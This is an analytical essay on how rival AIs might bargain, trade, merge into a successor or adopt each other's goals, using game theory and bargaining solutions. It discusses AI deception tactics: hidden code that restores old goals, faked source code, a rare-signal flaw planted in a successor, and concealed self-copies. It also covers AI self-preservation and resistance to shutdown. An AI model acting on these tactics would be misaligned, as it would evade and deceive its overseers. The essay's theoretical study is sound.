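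But sharing values may not protect both original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI that form an alliance and each adopt a goal that gives half weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. Suppose war would leave 5 paperclips and 5 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 12 thumbtacks. At half weight each, war scores 5 and giving in scores 6, so both AIs give in. The paperclip AI would have fought for the 5 paperclips if it had kept its original goal, but it has now agreed to rid the universe of paperclips.

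To prevent this, the paperclip AI could include a safeguard in the first change against accepting any later change that left it worse off by its original goal. It would still have to convince its partner that the first change was secure. Miller and colleagues point out that a thumbtack AI may not trust a rival's newly adopted value for thumbtacks if the next change could easily erase it.

### The case for territory

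Whether or not it is efficient, dividing territory lets each AI inspect much of what it relies on. It can watch for fleets crossing the border and factories on the wrong side without understanding how its rival's mind works, whereas a deal about values depends on facts about that mind. But each side must tolerate whatever the other does on its own land, and some values may not allow that.

A division is also easier to reverse. If one AI breaks a trade agreement, the other can stop trading and still has its own territory. They can reduce the risk further by trading in small steps. In the two-region example, they could swap a tenth of the land at a time, so an AI that handed over its portion and received nothing back would lose only that tenth. Two AIs that have transferred everything to a successor can't withdraw if they later find a mistake in its design, because they have no resources left.

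Dividing territory leaves each side able to defend itself. The armies that guard the border use up resources, but they also discourage cheating. This protection lasts only while the balance of strength holds, since an AI that grew much stronger might do better by seizing the rest. Territory may therefore protect a weak AI little better than a promise would.

Division also doesn't require either AI to alter its goals. That matters if an AI has no explicit utility function to rewrite, or can't make the change without side effects. Division avoids a form of cheating that Miller and colleagues describe, in which an AI really adopts a new goal but first hides a program that will later restore the old one. The changed AI would not want to change back, so it would have to use resources to search its own code for anything its former self had hidden there. Its partner would also worry about a hidden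 program, and would offer less in return for the change.

AIs that stay separate can also each act on their own beliefs. In his second 2008 message, Dai imagined two AIs that find an alien safe with a combination lock. The contents are worth 3 units of utility, and trying a combination costs a dollar that could otherwise buy something worth 2. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs started from different prior probabilities. If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying its guess, which is more than 2, so each tries. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance and expect only 1.35 units from trying it, so it would leave the safe shut. Both AIs can foresee this, so both would refuse to merge.

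Here the AIs agree on what the contents are worth but still prefer to stay apart. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), which studies how one AI could serve two parties such as states or companies, notes that the parties may prefer separate systems if they can't agree on what policy a shared one should follow. Dividing territory lets each side act on its own judgement, but both may waste resources if both are wrong.

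### AIs that care about survival or about who acts

The case for merger is weaker if the AIs care about more than results. Bostrom notes that agents with human-like motives often seem to value their survival for its own sake. An artificial agent need not, but its designers might build it that way, deliberately or by accident. Such an AI would want compensation for shutting down. If it valued its survival as much as 3 paperclips, a merger that shut it down and produced 10 paperclips would be no better to it than surviving with 7. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a 2026 review, rates the evidence of self-preservation in current systems as weak, because the two studies it covers used artificial crises that may have prompted the behaviour.

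An AI that doesn't value survival for its own sake may still be reluctant to shut down. Omohundro expects that even a system with many copies would usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. If the paperclip AI were 99 per cent sure of itself and 95 per cent sure of the successor, the successor would have to promise about 4 per cent more paperclips to match what the AI could do alone. Good evidence about the successor would reduce the extra amount required, but no amount of it would remove the reluctance of an AI that valued its survival for its own sake.

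Some goals also refer to the agent that holds them, and philosophers call these agent-relative. One chess robot might want strong players to lose as many games as possible, while another might want to beat them itself. The first could let a better player take over, but the second would place no value on another machine's wins. An AI that wanted to keep its own promises, or to be the one that served its owner, would also have agent-relative goals. A merger could satisfy such an AI only if the successor counted as the same agent, and whether it does may have no clear answer when two AIs rewrite themselves into one. Dividing territory avoids this question, and partial adoption avoids it for the stronger AI, which keeps running throughout.

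### When each arrangement is better

For AIs that care only about results, the choice depends mainly on how the risk of a failed merger compares with the continuing cost of staying separate. In the two-region example, let t be the fraction of output that trade uses up and d the fraction that each AI spends on defence against the other. Let q be the chance, in each AI's estimate, that the merger leaves it with nothing. Over a long enough period the one-off cost of building the successor becomes negligible. Trade is then worth 10 × (1 − t − d) to each AI and merger is worth 10 × (1 − q), so merger is better if

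q < t + d.

If trade uses up 1 per cent of output and defence 5 per cent, the AIs should merge if they estimate the risk at below 6 per cent, and trade if they estimate it higher. If they can neither trade nor redraw the border, each has only 6 × 0.95 = 5.7 after defence, and a merger is better even at a risk of 40 per cent.

Division is best when a border already leaves most resources with the AI that can use them best, or when the two AIs trust each other too little even to trade. Trade is better when resources are badly placed but the AIs can exchange them in small, visible steps. Merger has stricter requirements, because the AIs must be able to check the successor very reliably. They gain most from merging if the best uses of resources keep changing, if defence uses many resources, or if a single controller can achieve far more than two.

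Partial adoption suits a stronger AI that cares about its own survival, or whose machinery would take a lot of resources to replace. It can give the weaker AI the same benefits as a merger if the weaker AI can confirm that the change is real and permanent. If it can't, it will want its values to be given more weight. For example, if it thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the stronger AI would change back and make no thumbtacks, it would value a promise of 12.5 thumbtacks the same as a guaranteed 10.

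## How would two goals be combined into one?

Merger and partial adoption both need a formula for the combined goal. The usual candidate is a weighted sum of the two goals, which Dai suggested in 2008. The main argument for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and with the weights that Alexander's example suggests, the successor may make nothing that one of the original AIs values.

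### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI are designing a successor. Both rank gambles by expected utility, and they want the successor to do the same. They agree on the probability of every event. They also want the successor to respect unanimity, so that if both parents think one option is at least as good as another, the successor does too. Harsanyi proved that the successor's utility function must then have the form

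U = a × U(paperclips) + c × U(thumbtacks) + b,

where a and c are weights of zero or more and b is a constant that affects no decision. Diffractor, in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, concludes that weighting the parties' utility functions and adding them up is the only sane way to combine them.

A coin toss illustrates why the combined goal is a weighted sum. Suppose heads yields 10 paperclips and tails yields 10 thumbtacks. Each AI expects 5 of its own product from the toss, so if it values every unit equally, it is indifferent between the toss and a guaranteed 5 of each. The successor must then be indifferent too, so its score for 5 of each must be halfway between its scores for 10 paperclips and 10 thumbtacks. The same reasoning applies to every other gamble, and only a weighted sum meets all of these conditions.

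Harsanyi meant the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling case for adding up well-being, a step that earlier utilitarians had taken for granted. But Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he had not connected utilities of this kind with well-being, as Greaves (2016) reports in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. That objection matters little for a deal between AIs, because each AI judges the deal by its own utility function, whether or not the function measures anyone's well-being.

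If the two AIs rewrite themselves instead of building one successor, they need to adopt the same weights for the two goals. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a mathematical study of compromise between agents that cannot communicate, Treutlein (2023) proves that agents who maximise differently weighted sums miss possible gains if the trade-offs between their goals are smooth. The earlier two-region example, in which each region can make 10 of one product or 2 of the other, shows a similar loss. Suppose each AI holds half of each region, and one gives paperclips a weight of 0.9 while the other gives thumbtacks 0.9. Each will use all its land for the product it favours, so together they will make 6 of each product. With equal weights, they would make 10 of each.

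Harsanyi's conditions don't determine what the common weights should be. With a = 1 and c = 0, the successor makes only paperclips, yet it still respects unanimity, because whenever both parents think one option is at least as good as another, so does the successor. The weights have to come from somewhere else, such as the parents' relative strength.

### Why a 60-40 weighting may produce no thumbtacks

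Alexander's example suggests weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Let P and T be the shares of the universe that go to paperclips and thumbtacks, so that P + T = 1. The successor then maximises

0.6P + 0.4T = 0.4 + 0.2P,

which is highest when P = 1. A universe of nothing but paperclips scores 0.6, while the 60-40 universe that the parents had in mind scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Each unit of resources adds 0.6 as paperclips and only 0.4 as thumbtacks, so the successor never has a reason to make a thumbtack. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would lead to the same result. With equal weights, every division scores 0.5 and the successor has no reason to prefer one to another.

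The thumbtack AI would reject this deal because the merger would give it none of the 100 units, while it expects to get 36 from the war that destroys a tenth of everything.

A weighted sum can produce a mixture when some resources suit one product better. With weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, the unit in region 1 adds 6 to the total as paperclips and 0.8 as thumbtacks, while the unit in region 2 adds 1.2 as paperclips and 4 as thumbtacks. The successor therefore makes 10 paperclips in region 1 and 10 thumbtacks in region 2. Any weight on paperclips between about 0.17 and 0.83 would give the same result, since the weights only set how many thumbtacks the successor will give up for a paperclip.

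Diminishing returns also lead to a mixture. If the value each AI placed on its share grew with the square root of that share, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would give about 69 per cent of the universe to paperclips and 31 per cent to thumbtacks. AIs that wanted a 60-40 division would have to choose different weights.

Changing the unit in which an AI counts can reverse the result. Suppose one unit of resources makes a kilogram of either product. If both AIs count in kilograms, paperclips score 0.6 per unit of resources and thumbtacks 0.4. But if the thumbtack AI counts in pounds, at about 2.2 to the kilogram, thumbtacks score 0.4 × 2.2 = 0.88 and the successor makes only thumbtacks. The thumbtack AI's preferences are the same in either unit because, as Treutlein explains, multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves an agent's preferences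 unchanged. Adding a constant also doesn't change which option has the highest combined score, but multiplying by 2.2 has the same effect as giving the thumbtack AI 2.2 times the weight.

A discovery can also reverse the result. If the successor learned to make two thumbtacks from the material for one paperclip, each unit of resources made into thumbtacks would score 0.8, and the successor would switch all its production to thumbtacks. The parents could not prevent this just by agreeing on a unit at the start.

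They could instead use a general rule to put the two functions on a common scale. One rule gives each AI's worst outcome a score of 0 and its best a score of 1. In the 60-40 example both functions already run from 0 to 1, so the successor would still make only paperclips. Another rule rescales the functions to have the same variance, a measure of how widely an AI's scores differ across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld suggested this rule for agents that cannot interact. Treutlein reports that MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also support it because they think it gives every party the same chance of changing the joint decision.

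Treutlein objects that equal variance can leave a party worse off than it would be with no deal. In his example, two players each have two options, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Player 1's score | Player 2's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each does what is best for itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −2 |

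If all four outcomes count equally, the two players' scores already have the same variance, so the rule simply adds them. The total is highest when player 1 gives up 1 point so that player 2 can gain 3. Player 1 gets nothing in return, so it would refuse. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on how learning systems could come to cooperate, Baumann (2022) points out that economists do not usually count maximising a sum as a bargaining solution, because it can leave someone worse off than without an agreement.

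### Three ways to reach 60-40

The AIs could multiply their shares instead of adding them, with the weights as exponents:

P^0.6 × T^0.4.

A universe of nothing but paperclips now scores zero. An 80-20 division scores 0.459, an even division 0.500 and a 60-40 division 0.510, which is the maximum. Counting thumbtacks in pounds would multiply every score by about 1.37, so 60-40 would still score highest.

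The product does depend on where each AI's scale starts. Economists usually multiply the parties' gains over the disagreement point. The AIs expect 54 and 36 units from the war that would destroy 10 of the 100, so they would maximise (P − 54)^0.6 × (T − 36)^0.4, with P and T now in units. Of the 10 units saved by peace, 6 go to paperclips and 4 to thumbtacks, so the totals are again 60 and 40.

A successor that used the product as its utility function would sometimes act against the wishes of both parents. Suppose it can guarantee 60 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, or toss a coin for either 130 paperclips and no thumbtacks or 90 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The toss yields 65 paperclips and 45 thumbtacks on average, so both parents prefer it if they are risk-neutral. But the product is zero whichever way the coin lands, so the successor would refuse to toss it. Harsanyi's unanimity condition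 rules out such choices.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* makes a related objection to "geometric rationality", the name of a series of posts that includes Scott Garrabrant's *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (2022). An agent with a linear utility function values a guaranteed half and a 50% chance of the whole equally. A rule that favours the guaranteed half therefore adds a concern for safety or equality that the parties do not have.

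The parents can avoid the problem by calculating the product only once for each whole plan the successor might follow, using what each parent expects to get from it. A plan that includes the coin toss scores higher than the guarantee, because both parents expect more from it. The successor would have to stick to the plan afterwards, because if it recalculated the product after the coin had landed on paperclips, it would want to make some thumbtacks too.

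Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, proposed keeping the weighted sum but drawing the weights by lottery. The parents bargain over the probability of each set of weights, and the successor keeps the set that is drawn. In the 60-40 case, they could agree on a 60 per cent chance that paperclips get a weight of 0.51 and a 40 per cent chance that they get 0.49. If all resources serve equally well for either product, the successor makes only paperclips or only thumbtacks. On average, the paperclip parent gets 60 units out of 100 and the thumbtack parent gets 40.

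The lottery is less reckless than it sounds, because the AIs need it only when neither of them minds the gamble. If each extra unit mattered less to either AI than the last, some fixed pair of weights would produce a mixture without a lottery. AIs with increasing returns, like Tomasik's agent that values large brains, would prefer the lottery to a fixed division.

The drawn weights should stay close to the point where the two products tie. If the parents drew lots between a pure paperclip maximiser and a pure thumbtack maximiser, the winner would also use the region that suits the other product. In the two-region example, it would make 12 of its own product and none of the other, so the parents would expect 7.2 and 4.8 of their respective products. With weights of 0.51 or 0.49, the successor would make 10 of each either way.

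*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests another way to deal with ties, which is to alter the parties' utility functions slightly so that returns diminish. Suppose both AIs agreed to count the last unit of resources as worth 2 per cent less than the first. A weight of about 0.501 on paperclips would then give a 60-40 division. Weights between about 0.495 and 0.505 would cover every division from no paperclips to only paperclips. The AIs would therefore have to set the weight very precisely, because a small error in measuring either product would give a division far from the one they intended.

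The parents could also fix resource shares in advance. The successor would spend 60 per cent of its resources on paperclips and 40 per cent on thumbtacks, so the parents wouldn't have to compare their utility functions. But this loses much of the benefit of pooling. If the successor spent 60 per cent of each region's resources on paperclips, it would make 7.2 paperclips and 4.8 thumbtacks where it could have made 10 of each. It could do better by treating the shares as two accounts that trade with each other, but the parents would then need a rule for dividing the gains from that trade.

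| Rule | 100 units that suit both products equally | Two-region example | Does the unit of counting matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.6 and 0.4 | 100 paperclips, no thumbtacks | 10 of each | Yes |
| Weighted product, 0.6 and 0.4 | 60 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks | 10 of each | No |
| Lottery between weights of 0.51 and 0.49 | 60% chance of all paperclips, 40% chance of all thumbtacks | 10 of each | Yes |
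| Fixed resource shares, 60% and 40% | 60 paperclips, 40 thumbtacks | 7.2 paperclips, 4.8 thumbtacks | No |

The product does best in this comparison, provided that the parents apply it to the whole plan at the start. They can use it to choose an outcome and then, as Treutlein suggests, find weights for which that outcome maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The successor then maximises that sum, with a lottery or a stated share to settle any ties. All of this assumes that each AI has a utility function to combine, which present systems may not have.

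### Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky?

With equal exponents, the product rule is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. If the parties would get d₁ and d₂ without a deal, it selects the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

This is the only rule that meets all four of the following conditions. The outcome is Pareto optimal. Parties in identical positions get identical results. Changing the units of a party's utility function doesn't change the outcome. Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change it either, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

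The exponents 0.6 and 0.4 violate the second condition, because they favour one party even when the positions are otherwise identical. Without that condition, any positive exponents that add up to 1 are allowed, so the AIs still need a reason to choose a particular pair. One possible reason comes from models in which the parties take turns making offers and each round carries a small risk that the talks will collapse. As that risk shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the Nash solution. Treutlein notes that a party that discounts the future more heavily has a weaker position in such models. The exponents could therefore reflect how patient the parties are, which may have little to do with their chances in a war.

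The main alternative is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could make over the disagreement point. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with a condition called monotonicity. Roughly, if one party's best possible outcome improves and the other's does not, the first party should not end up with less.

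The two rules can give different results. Suppose 100 units of resources are available, neither AI gets anything without a deal, and the thumbtack AI has no use for more than 50 units. The Nash solution gives each AI 50 units, because 50 × 50 is the largest product they can reach. That is all the thumbtack AI can use, but only half of what the paperclip AI can use. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the paperclip AI 66.7 units and the thumbtack AI 33.3, so each gets two-thirds of its best possible outcome.

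Each AI can defend the rule that favours it. The thumbtack AI can say that both rules would have divided the 100 units equally if it had been able to use them all. It should not get less, it can argue, for being unable to use shares it would not have received anyway. The paperclip AI can reply that a fair division depends on what each side gives up, and that under the Nash solution it makes the whole sacrifice. Neither argument rests on a factual mistake, and which one prevails determines who gets 16.7 of the units. The AIs could bargain over which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that bargain too.

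Baumann gives an example of how cooperation can fail even when each side knows exactly what the other would gain. One party thinks the Nash solution is fair, the other prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky, and each sees the other's proposal as exploitation.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because agents that cannot communicate might all settle on it independently. He also argues that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats groups badly. In his example, two of three parties have the same goal, and cooperation creates one unit of gain to divide between that goal and the third party's. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each goal half, while the Nash solution would give the shared goal two-thirds. The Nash result may seem fairer, but it could also tempt an AI to split into copies before the bargaining starts.

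### When the AIs disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parties to agree on probabilities, but rival AIs may not. Andrew Critch showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that an agent serving two parties with different beliefs should not keep fixed weights on their goals. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a later version of the proof. In both papers, the parties agree on a policy, which an agent then follows on their behalf while making observations. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal depends on what each party expects from it, given that party's own beliefs.

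Under any Pareto optimal policy, the agent uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party's goal. After each observation, it also adjusts the weights by the rule

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the party gave to the observation,

and then rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the weights start equal, and the agent observes something that the paperclip AI had given a probability of 0.9 and the thumbtack AI 0.1. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A second observation of the same kind would move them to about 0.988 and 0.012.

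Small differences in accuracy also add up. If one party gave a probability of 0.6 to each of twenty observations and the other gave 0.5, their initially equal weights would become about 0.975 and 0.025.

Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

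No fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is below one-third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is above two-thirds, the robot always gives it to Alice. Between those values, it cuts the cake in half. Critch and Russell show that breaking ties at the boundaries by colour doesn't help. With shifting weights, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 if the cake is red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it scores 20, so the robot gives her all of it.

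The proof imagines a coin toss, with the weights as its odds, that decides whether the world works as Alice believes and only her goal counts, or works as Bob believes and only his goal counts. A policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it is the best policy for an agent facing that gamble with suitable odds. The agent would use its observations to infer how the coin landed, and Bayes' rule would move its odds towards whichever party had predicted better. Those odds are the shifting weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, no observation favours either of them, so the weights stay constant and Harsanyi's formula follows as a special case.

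Both parties have reason to agree to this beforehand, since it is in effect a bet for control of the robot and each expects to be right. In the cake example, Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her weight will rise to 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.1, so she expects a weight of 0.82 on average. Bob expects the same for his own.

If all resources are equally good for making either AI's product and neither AI has diminishing returns, a successor that starts with equal weights on their two goals will give the whole universe to the AI that predicted slightly better.

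The result also helps with the alien safe that Dai used to show why two AIs might refuse to merge. Each AI was 90 per cent sure of a different combination, and a successor that averaged their beliefs would leave the safe shut. But a successor could try both combinations and use the contents for whichever AI had guessed right. Each parent would then expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units, the same as it would expect alone. The example is therefore an argument against averaging the parents' beliefs. Two AIs that disagree can still gain from a merger if the successor settles their bets.

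### What the shifting-weights result leaves out

Critch's rule, like Harsanyi's, does not specify the starting weights. A policy that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto optimal, so the parties still have to bargain over the weights and check that each does better than it would without a deal. The rule also does not settle ties between outcomes with the same weighted total.

Both versions of the proof also assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and has chosen not to change its own in response. This is unlikely if one AI has evidence the other lacks, because the less informed AI should want to learn from its rival before it bets. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* suggests that the less informed AI might give up some weight in exchange for information. A party may also gain by misreporting its beliefs or its fallback position.

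Dai questioned whether the result would apply to advanced AIs. When a commenter raised it under his 2019 post on coordination between AIs, he replied that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two agents using such a procedure could merge into one that also uses it. He suspected that updateless decision theory might be such a procedure. An agent following this theory chooses a complete policy using its initial beliefs and does not reconsider that policy as evidence comes in. Dai made an exception for uncertainty about logic and mathematics, which Critch's paper also leaves out, and said he had not spent much time on the question.

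The mathematics gives his suspicion some support. The parties choose the policy before the agent has seen anything, and at that stage the policy maximises a sum with fixed weights. The weights shift only when someone works out, after an observation, what the agent should do next. The parties could also redescribe their difference in beliefs as a difference in values, as a participant in the 2017 LessWrong discussion suggested. Alice and Bob would then use the same probabilities, and a fixed weighted sum would be enough.

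Describing the successor as updateless doesn't change who gets the cake. It would still give Alice the whole cake if the cake turned out to be red, and Bob would get nothing from a deal he had expected to be worth 27. Critch and Russell accept that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to uphold them once they know who has won. After a full merger, the losing AI no longer has the resources to object. But in partial adoption, the stronger AI's predictions may be the ones that fail, and it would then have to give thumbtacks more and more weight while it still controlled everything.

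## How could the bargain be carried out and kept?

Merger and partial adoption both leave the weaker AI unable to defend itself, so it will agree only if it can rely on the stronger AI or the successor to keep the deal. If the stronger AI would later gain by breaking the deal, and both know this beforehand, the weaker AI has good reason to keep its forces and fight. This is a commitment problem, which Fearon treats as an explanation for war separate from private information.

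### Rolling a die instead of fighting

In 2019 a commenter suggested to Dai that two agents who agree about who would win a war will skip it. Dai replied that this works only if they can enforce their agreements. In his example, country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, both know this, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die instead, with nine faces giving B to A. But if A loses the roll, it can still go to war, with a 90 per cent chance of winning. A's probability of taking over B is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

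Dai did not say what the two countries were fighting over. If it were worth $100 trillion, they could expect the following amounts, in trillions of dollars.

| What happens | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| They fight at once | 89 | 9 |
| They roll, and both accept the result | 90 | 10 |
| They roll, and A attacks if it loses | 98.9 | 0.9 |

Before the roll, both countries would like the result to be binding, because each could then expect to get $1 trillion more than from war. But if A lost the roll, it would choose a war worth $89 trillion over getting nothing. B can foresee this, so it refuses to roll and fights. A is $1 trillion worse off because it cannot commit in advance to accepting a losing roll.

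Dai also considered a surrender, in which B would let A take over and A would compensate B for giving up its one-in-ten chance of winning. On the same figures, B would accept anything above $9 trillion and A would pay up to $11 trillion. But after the takeover, A could seize all of B's property, including the compensation.

Companies can make deals like this because a court will enforce them. One participant in the 2017 discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* said that enforced property rights make such deals possible in a market economy. Where enforcement is imperfect, each side has to assume that the other will exploit the gaps, so they settle for a less efficient deal.

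Powell finds the same mechanism in several kinds of war. A large and rapid shift in power can break a bargain, because the side that gains power has no reason to honour terms that reflect its old position. A state may attack a rising rival before it becomes too strong, or strike first because doing so gives it an advantage. Two states may also fail to agree on something that affects their future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis or the Golan Heights in 1967. An AI that surrenders everything at once causes the largest possible shift in power.

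### A winner that wants what the loser wanted

The compensation promised in Dai's example is unsafe because the AI that owes it still wants the resources for itself. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI are disputing 100 units of resources, and the thumbtack AI surrenders in return for a promise that the paperclip AI will spend 10 units on thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI still values only paperclips, it would lose 10 units' worth of paperclips by keeping the promise and gain nothing, since the thumbtack AI can no longer punish it.

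Now suppose that A has adopted a goal for which a 90-10 division is best, such as the weighted product from the previous section with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1. This goal gives the 90-10 division a score of 0.722, a 95-5 division 0.708 and a universe of only paperclips zero. A could take back the resources it set aside for thumbtacks, but that would make things worse by its own standards.

The new goal also gives A a reason to protect the arrangement, since an AI that really values thumbtacks would resist any plan to stop valuing them. If A had only made a promise, it would be glad to find a loophole.

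A change of goal can also cover events that no contract mentions. If A promised 10 units of resources and then discovered another 50, it would still owe only 10. An AI with the new goal would divide all 150 in the same ratio and spend 15 on thumbtacks. The parties would not have to foresee the discovery or agree on how to interpret the contract.

All this holds once A has changed, but it gives A no motive to go through with the change and B no way to tell whether A has.

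### Who goes first?

If the thumbtack AI surrenders first, the paperclip AI has no reason to change its values. It judges the change by its current goal, and by that measure it would lose 10 units. It is in the same position as country A after losing the roll.

If the paperclip AI changes first, the thumbtack AI may decide to fight. It still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and would then make 100 units of thumbtacks. If it lost, the changed paperclip AI would make 10 anyway. Fighting would therefore give it an average of 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 units, or 18 after subtracting the 1 unit used up in the war. Surrender would give it only 10. Losing to a rival that already cares about thumbtacks is less bad for the thumbtack AI, so the paperclip AI should not change while the thumbtack AI is still armed.

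The paperclip AI might instead install a mechanism that would change its values as soon as the thumbtack AI surrendered. But until then it would still want only paperclips, so it would have strong reason to build in a way to disable the mechanism, and to do so once the thumbtack AI had disarmed. The paperclip AI must therefore be unable to interfere with the mechanism, and the thumbtack AI must be able to verify this.

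One participant in the 2017 discussion said that sufficiently rational agents should be able to commit themselves in advance. The participant admitted that this was a high standard of rationality, and did not explain how agents could meet it. Another participant doubted that great intelligence gives an agent this ability.

### Building the successor together

A participant in the same discussion proposed a procedure in which neither AI has to go first. The two AIs bargain over the design of a joint AI, build it in a place that both can monitor, gradually transfer all their resources to it, and then shut down. The participant claimed that neither side would have to prove it was rational, because the AIs could design the process so that any departure by one side would help the other.

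Dai had earlier described much the same thing, calling it "secure joint construction". He adapted the idea from a suggestion by Tim Freeman, a participant in the SL4 discussions. Dai wanted something that could replace courts. He assumed that the AIs had already solved the separate problem of bargaining, and he explicitly assumed that the necessary technology existed.

**Agreeing on a design.** The two AIs have to agree on how much weight to give each one's values and how to treat their conflicting beliefs, and then write a program for the successor that both understand. If one of them is much better at designing AIs, it may be able to include a flaw that the other won't notice. For example, if the weaker AI values thumbtacks, the successor might drop them from its goal when it receives a rare signal. The weaker AI could insist on a simpler design that it can check, but it might also be less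 capable.

Human control may also complicate the design. In his 2019 post, Dai considered an AI that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, and that extends this control to its successors. He thought such an AI would apparently be unable to merge with one that humans did not control, or controlled in a different way. The other AI would hand its resources to a system that its partner's overseers could later alter.

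Both AIs can watch the successor being built, but they have to check the hardware as well as the code, because a correct program is no use to the thumbtack AI if the paperclip AI supplied a chip that runs something else. Each could bring its own instruments and test parts at random, or they could make every component on the site from raw materials. An AI that controlled the space around the site could also seize the successor before it could defend itself. Two AIs light years apart would have to send trusted equipment to the site, since neither could monitor it directly from home.

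Transferring all the resources in small steps limits what either AI can lose at one time, but an AI still loses the portion it sends if the other doesn't match it. Dai suggested removing this risk through the way the AIs program the successor. If B failed to transfer its resources, the successor would act exactly as A would, and if A failed, it would act exactly as B would. It would carry out the agreed plan only if both transferred theirs.

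To see how this changes the incentives, suppose A has 90 units of military force, B has 10, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total force. Both transfer their forces to the successor at the same rate, and the successor fights for whichever AI it believes has kept the agreement.

| Share transferred | A's chance if A breaks off | B's chance if B breaks off | B's chance if the successor wrongly blames A |
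|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 81% | 9% | 19% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% | 55% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 91% |

Each transfer makes it less attractive to break off. If A broke off halfway, it would be fighting with 45 units against the successor's 50 and B's remaining 5. The successor now enforces the bargain, as a court would, and each further transfer strengthens it and leaves the parties less to fight with.

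But the arrangement depends on the successor correctly judging who broke the agreement. If B could fake a breach by A at the halfway point, it would have a 55 per cent chance of taking everything, which is worth far more to B than the 10 units it would get from the deal. A could also gain by framing B, but less, because its chance would rise only from 90 to 95 per cent. The successor would therefore need its own sensors, trusted by both parents, before it received any forces.

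An AI can't transfer some resources gradually. It may hold a single decisive weapon, or have rights and obligations towards third parties that don't automatically pass to a successor. Forces may also be unable to fight while in transit. If a surprise attack would succeed then, the transfer creates the kind of first-strike advantage that Powell associates with war.

An objection in the discussion was that if two AIs agree to shut down at the same moment, either can cheat by staying on. This matters less if they have already transferred everything else, because the successor can then switch them off. The greater danger is that one of them has kept something back, since the successor can confirm that it received everything on the agreed list but not that the list was complete. A fleet is hard to hide, but a copy of an AI may need only some storage and a way to restart.

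A small hidden reserve may not be enough to defeat a successor that controls everything else. If A had kept back 5 of its 90 units, it would face a successor with the other 95 of the combined 100. The reserve would be more dangerous if A also knew of a weakness in the successor's design, so the two kinds of cheating work best together.

### Faked source code

Alexey Turchin, a writer on AI risk, raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. An AI can tell another what its goal is and send its source code as proof, but the other has no reason to believe the code is real. He thought proof would become harder as both AIs advanced, so each would always suspect the other of cheating. He had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, although he admitted this was too strong. He allowed an exception for two copies of the same program, but added that even they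 might cheat.

Turchin also argued that an AI able to prove it always cooperates could fake such a proof. A mathematical proof about a program is hard to fake because the other AI can check each step, but an AI can give a valid proof about a program it isn't running.

One reply was that an AI creating a new agent doesn't have to trust anyone's claims about that agent's code. It can build the agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that it controls, and observe all its inner workings. Two AIs building a new system together can do the same. Neither has to believe what the other says about its own mind, since both original minds will be gone when the deal takes effect. They need to know only what the new system will do. This is also why Dai expected it to be easier to check an AI during construction than to check one that already exists.

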